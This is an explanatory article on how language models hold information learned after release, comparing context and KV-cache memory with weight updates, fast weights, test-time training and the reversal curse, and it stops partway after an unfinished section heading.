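# Memory in Context and Memory in Weights: How Language Models Store What They Learn After Release

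## How a language model holds information

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their replies by repeating this calculation, adding one word or fragment at a time. Most of what such a model can state about the world comes from its training, which ends before its public release. People then use it for months, during which things happen that the training could not have covered, such as a change in the law or a rescheduled meeting.

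There are two ways to get new information into a model's answers. One is to put it in the context, the text that the model receives for a single request: the user's question, the conversation so far, the instructions of the company that runs the service, and any accompanying documents. The other is to change the weights, the numbers inside the model (billions in current systems) that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. For example, suppose a meeting has moved to Thursday and someone later asks what day it will be held. The model can answer correctly using either method, and the person can't tell from the answer which one was used.

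### The fact in the prompt

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. Attention is the more relevant part for the Thursday fact.

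In each layer the model multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of weights and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the key marks what kind of information a token carries, the query marks what kind would be useful at the present position, and the value is the content that gets passed along. Suppose the prompt is "The meeting moved to Thursday. What day is the meeting?" and the model is about to produce its first word. It compares the query q of the last token with the key k of every token up to that point, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It divides each score by the square root of d, the length of the key vector, and turns the scores into shares that sum to one:

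aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share: Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. If training has produced good matrices, the token "Thursday" gets a large share in some layer, so its value dominates the output there, and later layers turn that output into a high probability for "Thursday" as the next word. A real model makes many such comparisons in parallel in every layer, and it usually takes several steps to get from the fact to the answer, none of which changes the weights.

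The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so a server computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache, the nearest thing to a memory on this route. Sabri Eyuboglu, technology chief of Engram, a startup that sells trained memory to businesses, said in the company's launch announcement (Engram, 2026) that the cache for a 70,000-word contract, about 400 kilobytes of text, can take up more than 100 gigabytes. That is about 1.4 megabytes a word, or some seven megabytes for the five words of the Thursday fact. Engram has a product to sell, and the figure varies a good deal between models, but in a standard design the cache does grow with every token.

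When the conversation ends, the service discards the context and eventually the cache. The next conversation starts from the same weights without the sentence, so the model can't use the fact about Thursday unless someone supplies it again.

In-context learning is when a model does a task better because of examples or facts in its context, with no change to its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, dates the first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Companies have since competed to lengthen the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. When the text still doesn't fit, or nobody knows beforehand which text will matter, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches an outside store for relevant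 passages and adds them to the context. The model then processes those passages in the same way as the rest of the prompt. Assistants that search the web work this way.

### The fact in the weights

During training, the model predicts each token in a text from the tokens before it, and the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. For one token the loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The meeting moved to Thursday" and the model gave "Thursday" a probability of 2 percent, the loss for that token is 3.9 (using natural logarithms). At 50 percent it would be 0.7, and at 100 percent it would be 0.

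Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient update moves each weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The factor η, the learning rate, keeps the step small. After the update, the model gives "Thursday" a slightly higher probability when it follows the same opening words. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, usually averaging over many passages for each step. They occasionally save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

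After the updates, the model no longer needs the original sentence. Every calculation uses the weights, so the changes will still affect questions about the meeting next month, whoever asks them. They also affect questions about other meetings and unrelated subjects. The effect on unrelated subjects is usually tiny, but nothing in the procedure confines the change to the subject that prompted it. The model doesn't store "Thursday" in any single place. The update changes a great many weights slightly, and those weights already served other purposes, which is why new training can damage old knowledge (researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting). Raising the probability of one sentence also doesn't ensure that the model can answer every question that depends on it.

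Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on new data, using the same kind of update. Fine-tuning all the weights takes a lot of computation and requires the developer to store a complete second model. A less demanding method is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays fixed. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W.

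Transformer compares a LoRA adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe, although no sensible number of notes will turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini in this way. An adapter is attractive for the Thursday fact because it can belong to one firm or one person, and the operator can detach it. While attached, it affects every request that passes through it, just as the other weights do.

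### Train, freeze, release

Developers do nearly all of a model's training before release. A long first phase, pretraining, sets the weights using a huge body of text. Shorter phases then shape the model's behaviour. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers guide the updates to the weights. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the resulting checkpoint and releases it. Telling the model in a chat that it did well doesn't change its weights, which stay the same until the company releases another version.

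In a March 2026 paper, which The Indian Express summarised in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik object that all the learning happens offline and is managed by human experts, who collect the data, design the training, and rebuild the model when it fails in a new situation.

Developers freeze models partly for technical reasons, most obviously forgetting, and partly out of prudence. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart of IBM said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, published around November 2025. A model that kept learning might start to behave differently for different users, which Goodhart saw as a problem for both security and consistency. Transformer adds that malicious users could sabotage such a model, training it into racism simply by giving it feedback. Testing is another reason, because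 results hold for the checkpoint that was tested and each update produces a different one.

Still, freezing the weights is only a convention, and researchers have begun to depart from it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers and a means of running itself. The model identified where it was failing and edited the weights responsible without using gradients. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points. Size seems to matter, since within one family of models only the largest improved, while the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves.

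### What assistants call memory

The main assistants can remember things between chats. If a user tells one on Monday that a meeting has moved, it may take account of the change in a new chat on Wednesday. In the products of late 2026, this works by the first route. Software keeps notes outside the model and places them in its context when they seem relevant. This arrangement is called text memory below.

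Claude saves "topics" during a chat, such as a deadline that moves, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can read, rewrite or delete each topic in the settings, and the correction applies in every later conversation. An older version, which a few organisations still have, keeps one summary and refreshes it every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic combined the memories of the chatbot and Cowork, its agent for computer tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. A separate function searches old chats by retrieval and cites the ones it used. Claude stores its memories separately from the chats, so deleting a chat leaves the memories from it in place.

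*Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions*, by Engineer's Codex, describes the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The memory is a folder of files on the user's own machine, and the first 200 lines of its index, MEMORY.md, load into every new session.

ChatGPT's system is more elaborate. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, mostly things users had told it to remember, and the list tended to go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats to keep a memory state up to date. A stronger version followed on 4 June 2026, the date of Bonifacic's report, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. After a trip, for example, the system should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July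 2026".

According to OpenAI, dreaming produces context for new chats, although the process sounds like overnight training. Users can read and correct a summary of that context. OpenAI does not specify the exact format of the memory state. It warns on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary can leave out details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it.

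Gemini likewise draws on past chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a memory summary that users can view, edit and delete, which Tom's Guide reported in *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* on 11 November. Such a memory probably consists of text, judging by Google's tool for switching from a rival assistant. As Google explains in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, the user copies a ready-made request into the old assistant, gets back a summary of personal details and pastes that into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, found that the text pasted in Google's demonstration was titled "User Onboarding Memory Log". A summary in English can be moved this way because it works in both companies' models, while weight changes made for one model would be useless in the other.

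Chats can also affect weights, but slowly, through the training of later models. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and Google has a comparable setting, "Keep activity". If the user leaves the setting on, the sentence about the meeting could become a tiny part of the training data for a later model that serves everyone. This process does not explain how the assistant can mention Thursday's meeting on Wednesday.

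### Two disagreements

Information in a language model's context is usually described as temporary, and information in its weights as lasting. Researchers disagree about whether this distinction is real. Those who doubt it note that attention also changes a model's answers in response to new data, and that some models have fast weights, which change while the model reads and usually reset for the next input. The distinction is weaker still if a model can edit its own weights during ordinary use. In a commentary on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) highlights the claim that the separation between training and use is "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". Other researchers hold that context and weights support different kinds of learning, even if they share some of the same mathematics.

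People in the field also disagree on a practical question, which is whether continual learning should happen in context or in the weights. Continual learning means learning after release without losing earlier abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that its absence from language models is a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it less difficult than it seems. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, in which case a released model's weights would not need to change. The publication Transformer, which collected these views, argues that a model with frozen weights and a database of notes can only look things up and cannot learn from its mistakes.

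Companies are now betting on the opposite of Lambert's answer. Engram raised $98 million to train a compact memory for each customer, and claims to match or beat leading models with up to a hundredth of the tokens. Its chief executive, Dan Biderman, dismisses the memory features in today's products as sticky notes and documents retrieved mid-conversation. Engram's proposal counts as weight memory if that term means information from use that someone has written into weights and that lasts beyond the request.

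Whichever route becomes standard, someone will be responsible for what the model has learned, and three terms often come up in discussions of that responsibility. Provenance is the record of which source a piece of learned information came from, such as who announced that the meeting had moved, and when. Knowledge editing means changing weights so that a model gives a different answer about one particular fact, such as Friday instead of Thursday. Auditing means examining a system to establish what it has learned and how it behaves, which is much harder if the model learned about the meeting after the audit.

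## The view that attention and gradient updates are one kind of memory

Some researchers think the difference between a temporary cache and lasting weights has more to do with how companies run their servers than with how a model stores information. In their view, reading a sentence and training on it can be the same calculation, differing only in how long the result lasts. The algebra behind this claim is about 50 years older than the transformer, the attention-based network that most of today's language models use.

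### What a gradient step stores

Take the simplest kind of layer, a single matrix of weights W that turns an input vector k into an output Wk. Suppose the right output is v, and the loss is half the squared distance between the two, L = ½‖v − Wk‖². The gradient of this loss is −(v − Wk)kᵀ, where kᵀ is k written as a row, so that a column times a row gives a matrix of the same shape as W. A gradient update with learning rate η is then

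W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

The update multiplies the error by the input that produced it and adds the product to the weights. Let eₜ stand for the error at step t, scaled by η. If the layer started with weights W₀ and has since trained on the inputs k₁, k₂ and so on, its weights are now

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜkₜᵀ

and its output for a new input q is

Wq = W₀q + Σₜ eₜ(kₜ·q)

The sum on the right is a form of attention in which the new input is the query, each past training input is a key, and each stored error eₜ is a value. The dot product of the query and a key sets how much of the corresponding error goes into the output. Ordinary attention also applies a softmax, which turns these dot products into shares. Attention without the softmax is called linear attention, and this is what a trained linear layer computes. The same holds for losses other than squared error, with eₜ equal to −η times the gradient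 of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

So the layer can be described either as a matrix of fixed size or as a list of every training input and its error, with attention over the list, and both descriptions give the same output for every input. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call the list the dual form and credit the mathematics to 1964 work on the perceptron. Their contribution was to build the list for real networks, layer by layer, and examine how attention was distributed over it.

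Irie and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and recorded every input to every layer, 384,000 of them over 3,000 updates. It got 97 percent of the test digits right. They then trained the same network on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell to 45 percent. In the dual form, the network forgets the digits because the clothing has been added to the sum, even though every digit is still there with its original error. One image of a 1 matched the stored digits well, but it also matched many dresses, which were labelled 3, and the network read it as a 3. They point out that hiding the clothing from the attention would restore the old accuracy. This requires having kept the list of inputs and errors, since W contains only the total.

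Keeping the list is infeasible for a large model because it grows with every training example. The same W can also be rewritten as attention in other ways. The rewriting applies to each linear layer separately, while a real network has nonlinear steps between its layers. The equality is still exact for any one linear layer.

### Two meetings in two weights

A small example shows the equality and can be checked by hand. Suppose the budget meeting is on the 3rd of the month and the staff meeting is on the 5th. The layer has two weights, which start at (0, 0), and the learning rate is 1. The budget meeting has key (1, 0) and value 3, and the staff meeting has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6 to reflect that both events are meetings.

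For the budget meeting, which comes first, the layer outputs 0, so the error is 3. The update adds 3 × (1, 0) to the weights, which become (3, 0). For the staff meeting, the layer outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which leaves an error of 3.2. The update adds 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8), and the weights become (4.92, 2.56).

For the staff meeting, the layer returns 4.92 × 0.6 + 2.56 × 0.8 = 5, which is right, but for the budget meeting it returns 4.92 instead of 3. The dual form gives the same wrong answer and shows why. The stored errors are 3 and 3.2, and the query (1, 0) weights them by 1 and 0.6, which gives 3 + 1.92 = 4.92. The second error, 3.2, depends on what the layer had already learned about the budget meeting, which complicates tracing or removing either fact later.

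Two weights are enough to hold both dates, since (3, 4) returns exactly 3 and 5. A single pass in this order misses those weights, but repeating the two updates gets closer. The answer for the budget meeting falls to 3.69 after the second round and 3.25 after the third. Learning the staff meeting first would have reached (3, 4) with the first update. That is a coincidence of the numbers, but it shows how much the order can matter when updates come one at a time. If the keys had been at right angles, neither update would have changed the answer stored by the other.

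Softmax attention instead keeps the same facts as two separate entries in the cache, so adding the staff meeting doesn't change the entry for the budget meeting. Reading can still blend the two entries. With the formula from the first section, a query equal to the budget key returns 3.86, but a query pointing the same way and twenty times as long returns 3.01, because the exponential exaggerates the difference between the scores. With the two weights, the longer query would only multiply the answer by twenty.

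| How the model holds the two dates | Budget meeting (correct: 3) | Staff meeting (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, after one gradient step per fact | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Weights, adding value × key without looking at the error | 6.00 | 6.80 |
| Softmax attention, query equal to the key | 3.86 | 4.14 |
| Softmax attention, query 20 times as long | 3.01 | 4.99 |

The case for a single kind of memory is weakest here because the exact equality is between gradient updates and linear attention, whereas the standard transformer uses softmax attention. Softmax lets a model read one entry with almost no contribution from the others.

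The gap shows up in practice. In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced an image classifier's softmax attention with linear attention without changing the trained weights. Its score fell from 72.05 percent to 3.71 percent, and thirty rounds of further training raised it only to 63.30 percent. The paper also gives the unifying view some support, though. Softmax attention can itself be written as a small two-layer network, with the cached keys as the first layer of weights and the cached values as the second. Seen that way, a transformer builds a network from its context without losing anything, but the network grows with every token it reads.

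### Fast weights

If attention can replace weights, a model could also use weights in place of a cache and change them as it reads. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces this idea to 1980s proposals for networks with a second, quickly changing set of connections. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system in which one network learns by gradient descent to program another. The first, slow network has ordinary weights. For each input, it produces two vectors, and their product updates the weights of the second, fast network, which serve as short-term memory.

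Today those two vectors would be called a key and a value. Without the softmax, the output of attention is Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), which equals (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. So instead of storing every key and value, the model can keep one matrix that stays the same size however long the text is. It adds vkᵀ to the matrix for each token and multiplies the matrix by the query to get the output. Schlag and colleagues show that this is Schmidhuber's scheme, apart from a normalising step in some versions.

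It does fill up. If each key has d numbers, no more than d keys can be at right angles to one another, so beyond d entries the answers must start to mix. Plain addition also has no way to correct an old entry, which is why it does so badly in the table above. Schlag and colleagues' remedy was to have the model first look up what the matrix returns for the new key and then write only the difference:

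W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The network computes β, the strength of the write, for each token. This update is known as the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. It is identical to the gradient step on squared error from the start of this section. A model that uses it does gradient descent on its own fast weights as it reads, and we can equally well describe the model as using a variant of attention. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to more elaborate slow and fast networks, which improved considerably on an older type of recurrent network in several Atari games.

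### Test-time training with key-value binding

A matrix is a very simple network, and several groups have since put something larger in its place. Test-time training means updating some of a model's weights or internal state while it is in use. In the version called key-value binding, a layer contains a small network f with fast weights θ, and does two things for each token:

θ ← θ − η∇L(f(k), v), then output f(q)

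The first step trains the small network to produce the token's value when given its key, and the second gives it the query. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, describe the purpose as compressing the growing KV cache into a fixed-size memory. If f is a single matrix and L is squared error, the first step is the delta rule. If L is instead the negative dot product −v·f(k), the step adds vkᵀ regardless of the error, as Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) derive in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*. So the familiar kinds of linear attention are test-time training with a single-matrix network and one of these two losses. A deeper f should, in principle, fit more key-value pairs with less interference between them.

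Ma and colleagues found that these networks forget too, while working on reconstructing moving three-dimensional scenes from video. They started from LaCT, a method that updates its fast weights once per large chunk of input, and it worked best when the whole input was a single chunk. With several chunks, the fast weights drifted away from what they had learned earlier, which the team compares to catastrophic forgetting. Their fix pulls important fast weights back towards a slowly moving average of their past values. With four chunks, it raised a standard measure of image quality from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels. They adapted the fix from elastic weight consolidation, a method invented to stop forgetting in ordinary training. Its success on fast weights is what one would expect if memory in context and memory in weights were the same kind of memory.

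Deep fast-weight networks haven't displaced softmax attention in language models so far. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs with 150 million weights each. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Titans, a fast-weight model from Google Research, scored 25.07 at best. The paper's own improved version scored 23.09, better than a plain transformer at 23.58 but worse than a stronger transformer at 22.39.

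### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) turns these equivalences into a general theory. It treats a model and its training as one system of nested learning problems. Each component has its own data, which the paper calls its context, and its own flow of gradients. Fast weights learn from the tokens of the current text, and pretraining is the same kind of process with a huge body of text as its context. The optimiser, which applies the gradients during training, also counts as a component that learns.

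This scheme distinguishes memories by how often they update. According to IBM, the fast components handle the immediate context, slower ones learn more stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. The researchers call this arrangement a continuum memory system. The frozen weights of a released chatbot are then at the slow end of the range, with an update frequency of zero.

*Nested Learning* also includes softmax attention in the theory, as a non-parametric solution to a regression problem. This means that attention keeps the data and uses it directly instead of fitting weights to it. If the shares are aᵢ, the attention output Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ is exactly the vector o that minimises Σᵢ aᵢ‖vᵢ − o‖². Attention solves a new regression for every query and then discards the solution, whereas a gradient step makes some progress on a regression and keeps it.

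There is some evidence that combining memories that update at different speeds helps. The researchers built a prototype, Hope, on top of Titans, and IBM reports that it had lower perplexity and higher accuracy than a standard transformer on language modelling and common-sense reasoning tests. The model in *TNT* also combines a slow memory, which updates every 2,048 tokens, with faster ones that reset periodically. Removing the slow memory raised perplexity from 21.04 to 25.60. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thinks that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce interference, but that Hope does not solve forgetting.

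However, ranking memories by update frequency doesn't show how much they mix their contents, which matters at least as much to someone who needs the date of a meeting. A KV cache and a delta-rule matrix both change with every token, so they rank the same. But the cache keeps the budget meeting and the staff meeting separate, while the matrix mixes them and returns 4.92.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

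If a gradient step is a kind of attention, perhaps attention to the examples in a prompt is also a kind of gradient step. In-context learning would then be ordinary training that doesn't change the model's stored weights.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave this idea a precise form. Their prompts contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, a different one for each prompt, followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. They wrote down query, key and value matrices with which one layer of linear attention makes exactly the prediction that a linear model would make after one gradient step on the pairs. Then they trained such a layer from scratch on thousands of prompts, to see what it would find for itself. It performed identically to the gradient step, its predictions were almost the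 same, and the match held for inputs on a scale that it had not seen in training. They suspected that something similar happens in language models, but expected their result to explain only a limited part of it.

Researchers disagree about which algorithm the models learn, even for this toy task. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that it is a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Von Oswald and colleagues had themselves noticed that deeper models correct for curvature and beat plain gradient descent.

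Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, made the more basic objection that language models don't necessarily imitate gradient descent just because a transformer can. The toy models had trained only on the kind of prompts used to test them, while language models pick up in-context learning from ordinary text. To match the hand-written matrices, LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, would need more than 99.99 percent of the entries in its key and query matrices to be zero, and its real matrices have far fewer zeros.

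They then tested LLaMA itself, either putting up to eight examples in its context or fine-tuning it on the same examples. The two methods' lists of the ten most likely next tokens overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning in most tests with few examples. For sorting news articles by topic, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69 percent, which was comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in its context.

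Another argument against equating the two is that the order of examples considerably affects a language model reading a prompt but doesn't affect gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages over them. Updates made one at a time do depend on order, as the two meetings showed. But when Shen and colleagues tested such updates, LLaMA was still much more sensitive to the order of its prompt than to the order of its training. I read these results as ruling out the simple claim that in-context learning equals fine-tuning the whole model.

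 They leave open whether it resembles an update to some smaller part of the model, since nobody could test every part.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, answer much of this by assuming far less. Their result holds for any kind of attention, any prompt and any weights, even random ones. Let a be the output of an attention layer for the current token when the context is absent, and a + δ the output when it is present. The next matrix in the network, W, then computes W(a + δ). Exactly the same result comes from leaving the context out and changing the matrix:

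W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The equation holds because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², which cancels the denominator. ΔW is a column times a row, like the product that a gradient step adds for one example. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two calculations agreed to about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended a version of the result to every position in the text and to later layers, again with tests on linear regression. The objection about order doesn't apply here because ΔW is calculated from the attention layer's actual output, so it changes whenever a new order changes that output.

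The drawback of this generality is that ΔW depends on a, and therefore on the token the model is processing. "The meeting moved to Thursday" corresponds to one weight change at the end of "What day is the meeting?" and another at the end of "Who is coming on Thursday?", so no single ΔW represents the sentence. The computer also never actually changes the weights, but runs ordinary attention throughout.

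The link to gradient descent is even weaker. As the prompt grows token by token, ΔW changes step by step, and Dherin and colleagues write each step as a gradient update. They concede that any series of additions can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit. Two other results support the comparison better. With linear attention and suitable weights, the loss is ordinary squared error on the examples, and in small regression models, the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. They also tried to find a single ΔW that would work for all questions about a context, by fitting it to as many as 100 sample queries. In a one-layer model, the more queries they used, the more closely it matched the effect of the full context on new queries. If this worked in a language model, it would be a way to turn a prompt into weights.

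### Running the update backwards

Test-time training seems to be the best case for a single kind of memory, because the model changes its weights by gradient descent to remember what it has read. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) confirm that this form of test-time training is equivalent to linear attention, but they cast doubt on whether the weight changes work as memory.

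Their theorem extends the derivation at the start of this section to deeper networks. Write the small network as f(x) = φ(x)W, where W is the last layer and φ is everything before it (vectors are rows here). One gradient step on a key k adds φ(k)ᵀg to W, where g is −η times the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. When the query arrives, the output is

φ′(q)(W + φ(k)ᵀg)

where φ′ is φ after its own update. This is linear attention with φ′(q) as the query, φ(k) as the key and g as the value. The same holds for a long series of tokens, and for updates with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step. The only requirement on the network is that its last layer be linear and have no constant term.

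If the inner updates work by memorising pairs of keys and values, then a closer fit to those pairs should give better results. Liu and colleagues tested this on LaCT and on an image classifier called ViTTT. They first gave trained models extra gradient steps per update, which improved the fit but made the results worse. They then retrained models from scratch with gradient ascent, so that every update pushed the small network away from the right values. The LaCT language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Finally, they gave the small network the key in place of the query, which should make any lookup fail, and perplexity was 16.18.

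Linear attention explains all three results. Extra steps at inference change the attention operation from the one the rest of the model was trained with. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of g, and the surrounding layers can learn to reverse it back. When a key replaces the query, it still passes through φ′, while the stored key passed through φ, so the model can learn to treat them differently.

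The ascent result is less damaging to the idea of memory than it first appears. Both tested models use the dot-product loss, under which descent adds value × key to the last layer and ascent subtracts it. If the layer stores −3 and −5 for the two meetings, multiplying by −1 later recovers 3 and 5. Squared error would have been a harder test, because ascent then makes the two-weight example return −7.08 and −8.6, and changing their signs doesn't give 3 and 5.

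The query result is also harder to interpret because LaCT combines its fast weights with ordinary attention over nearby text, and that attention may do some of the looking up. The query did matter in *TNT*, which builds on Titans. Li and colleagues added a step that moves each query closer to the keys the memory has seen, and removing that step raised perplexity from 21.04 to 22.01. But they also found that Titans works best when it updates at the same intervals as in training, even though more frequent updates should keep its memory fresher. That fits Liu and colleagues' explanation of why extra steps do harm.

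The evidence weakens the claim that the small network memorises in the strict sense, learning to return v for k so that the model can later look v up. Information from earlier tokens still reaches later ones through the fast weights, as it does in any linear attention. But the inner loss is a poor measure of how useful that information is, because the rest of the model has learned to use whatever fast weights the updates produce. Many of the components meant to improve the fit were unnecessary. Updating only the last layer lowered LaCT's perplexity to 15.93, and reducing the design to plain linear attention raised it only to 16.80 while making the layer many times faster.

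Liu and colleagues expect the same of Titans, which meets the conditions of their theorem, but had not tested this. Their analysis also leaves out end-to-end methods, in which the updates reduce the loss on the model's final task, such as predicting the next token, instead of an inner loss on keys and values. TTT-E2E is one such method, and Liu and colleagues class *Nested Learning* as another.

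## The view that context and weights support different kinds of learning

Even if attention and gradient updates share much of their algebra, a model may be able to do different things with what each stores. If "The meeting moved to Thursday" is in the prompt, a model can answer both "When is the meeting?" and "What is happening on Thursday?" After training on the same sentence, it may answer only the first. Researchers who think that context and weights support different kinds of learning rely mainly on experiments like this, which keep the facts the same and change only whether the model gets them from the prompt or from training.

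### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They had GPT-4 invent celebrities and give each a unique description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Because these people don't exist, a model could learn about them only from the experiment. The training sentences always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. A last 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model might learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases.

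The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked it for names, given the descriptions. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time when the description had come first in training. When the name had come first, it never produced the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. The pattern was the same with smaller versions of GPT-3, with LLaMA-7B, and with a larger dataset of 40,000 documents.

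The researchers also put a single statement in the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it the other way round. Every version of GPT-3 was right every time except the smallest, which scored 96.7 percent in one of the two directions. So these models could turn a statement round when it was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it in training.

The same pattern seemed to appear in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name 79 percent of the parents of 1,000 well-known celebrities, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Berglund and colleagues were cautious about this result because they didn't know which sentences GPT-4 had trained on.

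### Why the weights hold one direction

Berglund and colleagues suggested that the gradient update is "myopic". Training on "A is B" lowers −log p(B | A), which changes how the model processes A. No term in the loss depends on p(A | B), so nothing trains the model to produce A from B. The two-weight layer from the previous section has the same limitation. It maps the staff meeting's key to 5, but it has no key for "the 5th", so it can't map the date back to the meeting. When the sentence is in the prompt, both halves have entries in the KV cache, and a query can match either.

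But the failure is narrower than it first appeared. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on chat models and added multiple-choice questions. When LLaMA3-8B was trained on sentences that put the name first, it scored 2.7 out of 100 at producing the name from the description, but it picked the right name from four options 78.3 percent of the time. When the description came first in training, it scored 86.1 on the open question and 31.4 percent on the multiple choice, not much better than guessing.

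This odd pattern makes sense if the model recalls facts starting from names. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models mostly began with a name, and the answer options supply names to start from. If the name came first in training, the model can recall the description that goes with each name and compare it with the question. It can't do this if the description came first. On this reading, the weights contain the fact even when the model can't recall it from the name. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) similarly distinguish, for both context and weights, the information a memory stores about a question from the part the model fails to decode.

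Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, give a different account of how names cause the reversal curse. They trained ordinary transformers on artificial facts in which every entity was a single symbol with its own vector. The training data contained facts in both directions for some entities and in only one direction for others, and the models supplied most of the missing directions. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always ranks first, was between 0.81 and 0.98. So models trained on next-word prediction can, in principle, learn to reverse facts.

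In real text, a model has to build its representation of an entity from the tokens of the entity's name. It does this in the lower layers when the name is in the input, but it prepares to output a name in the upper layers, and Wang and Sun think the two representations often don't match. If two names activate some of the same units in a layer, a gradient step meant for one person also changes the other's vector, just as learning the staff meeting spoiled the date of the budget meeting. Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts entities instead of words. It could reverse facts, but less well the more people shared a first or last name.

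Newer models still have the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found reversal accuracy near zero in Gemma 3 4B, Google's open model, after ordinary fine-tuning. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuned on the invented celebrities, failed even with 16 attempts at each question. Neither model is the largest of its generation, but reversal accuracy had stayed flat from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest.

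### The same documents by two routes

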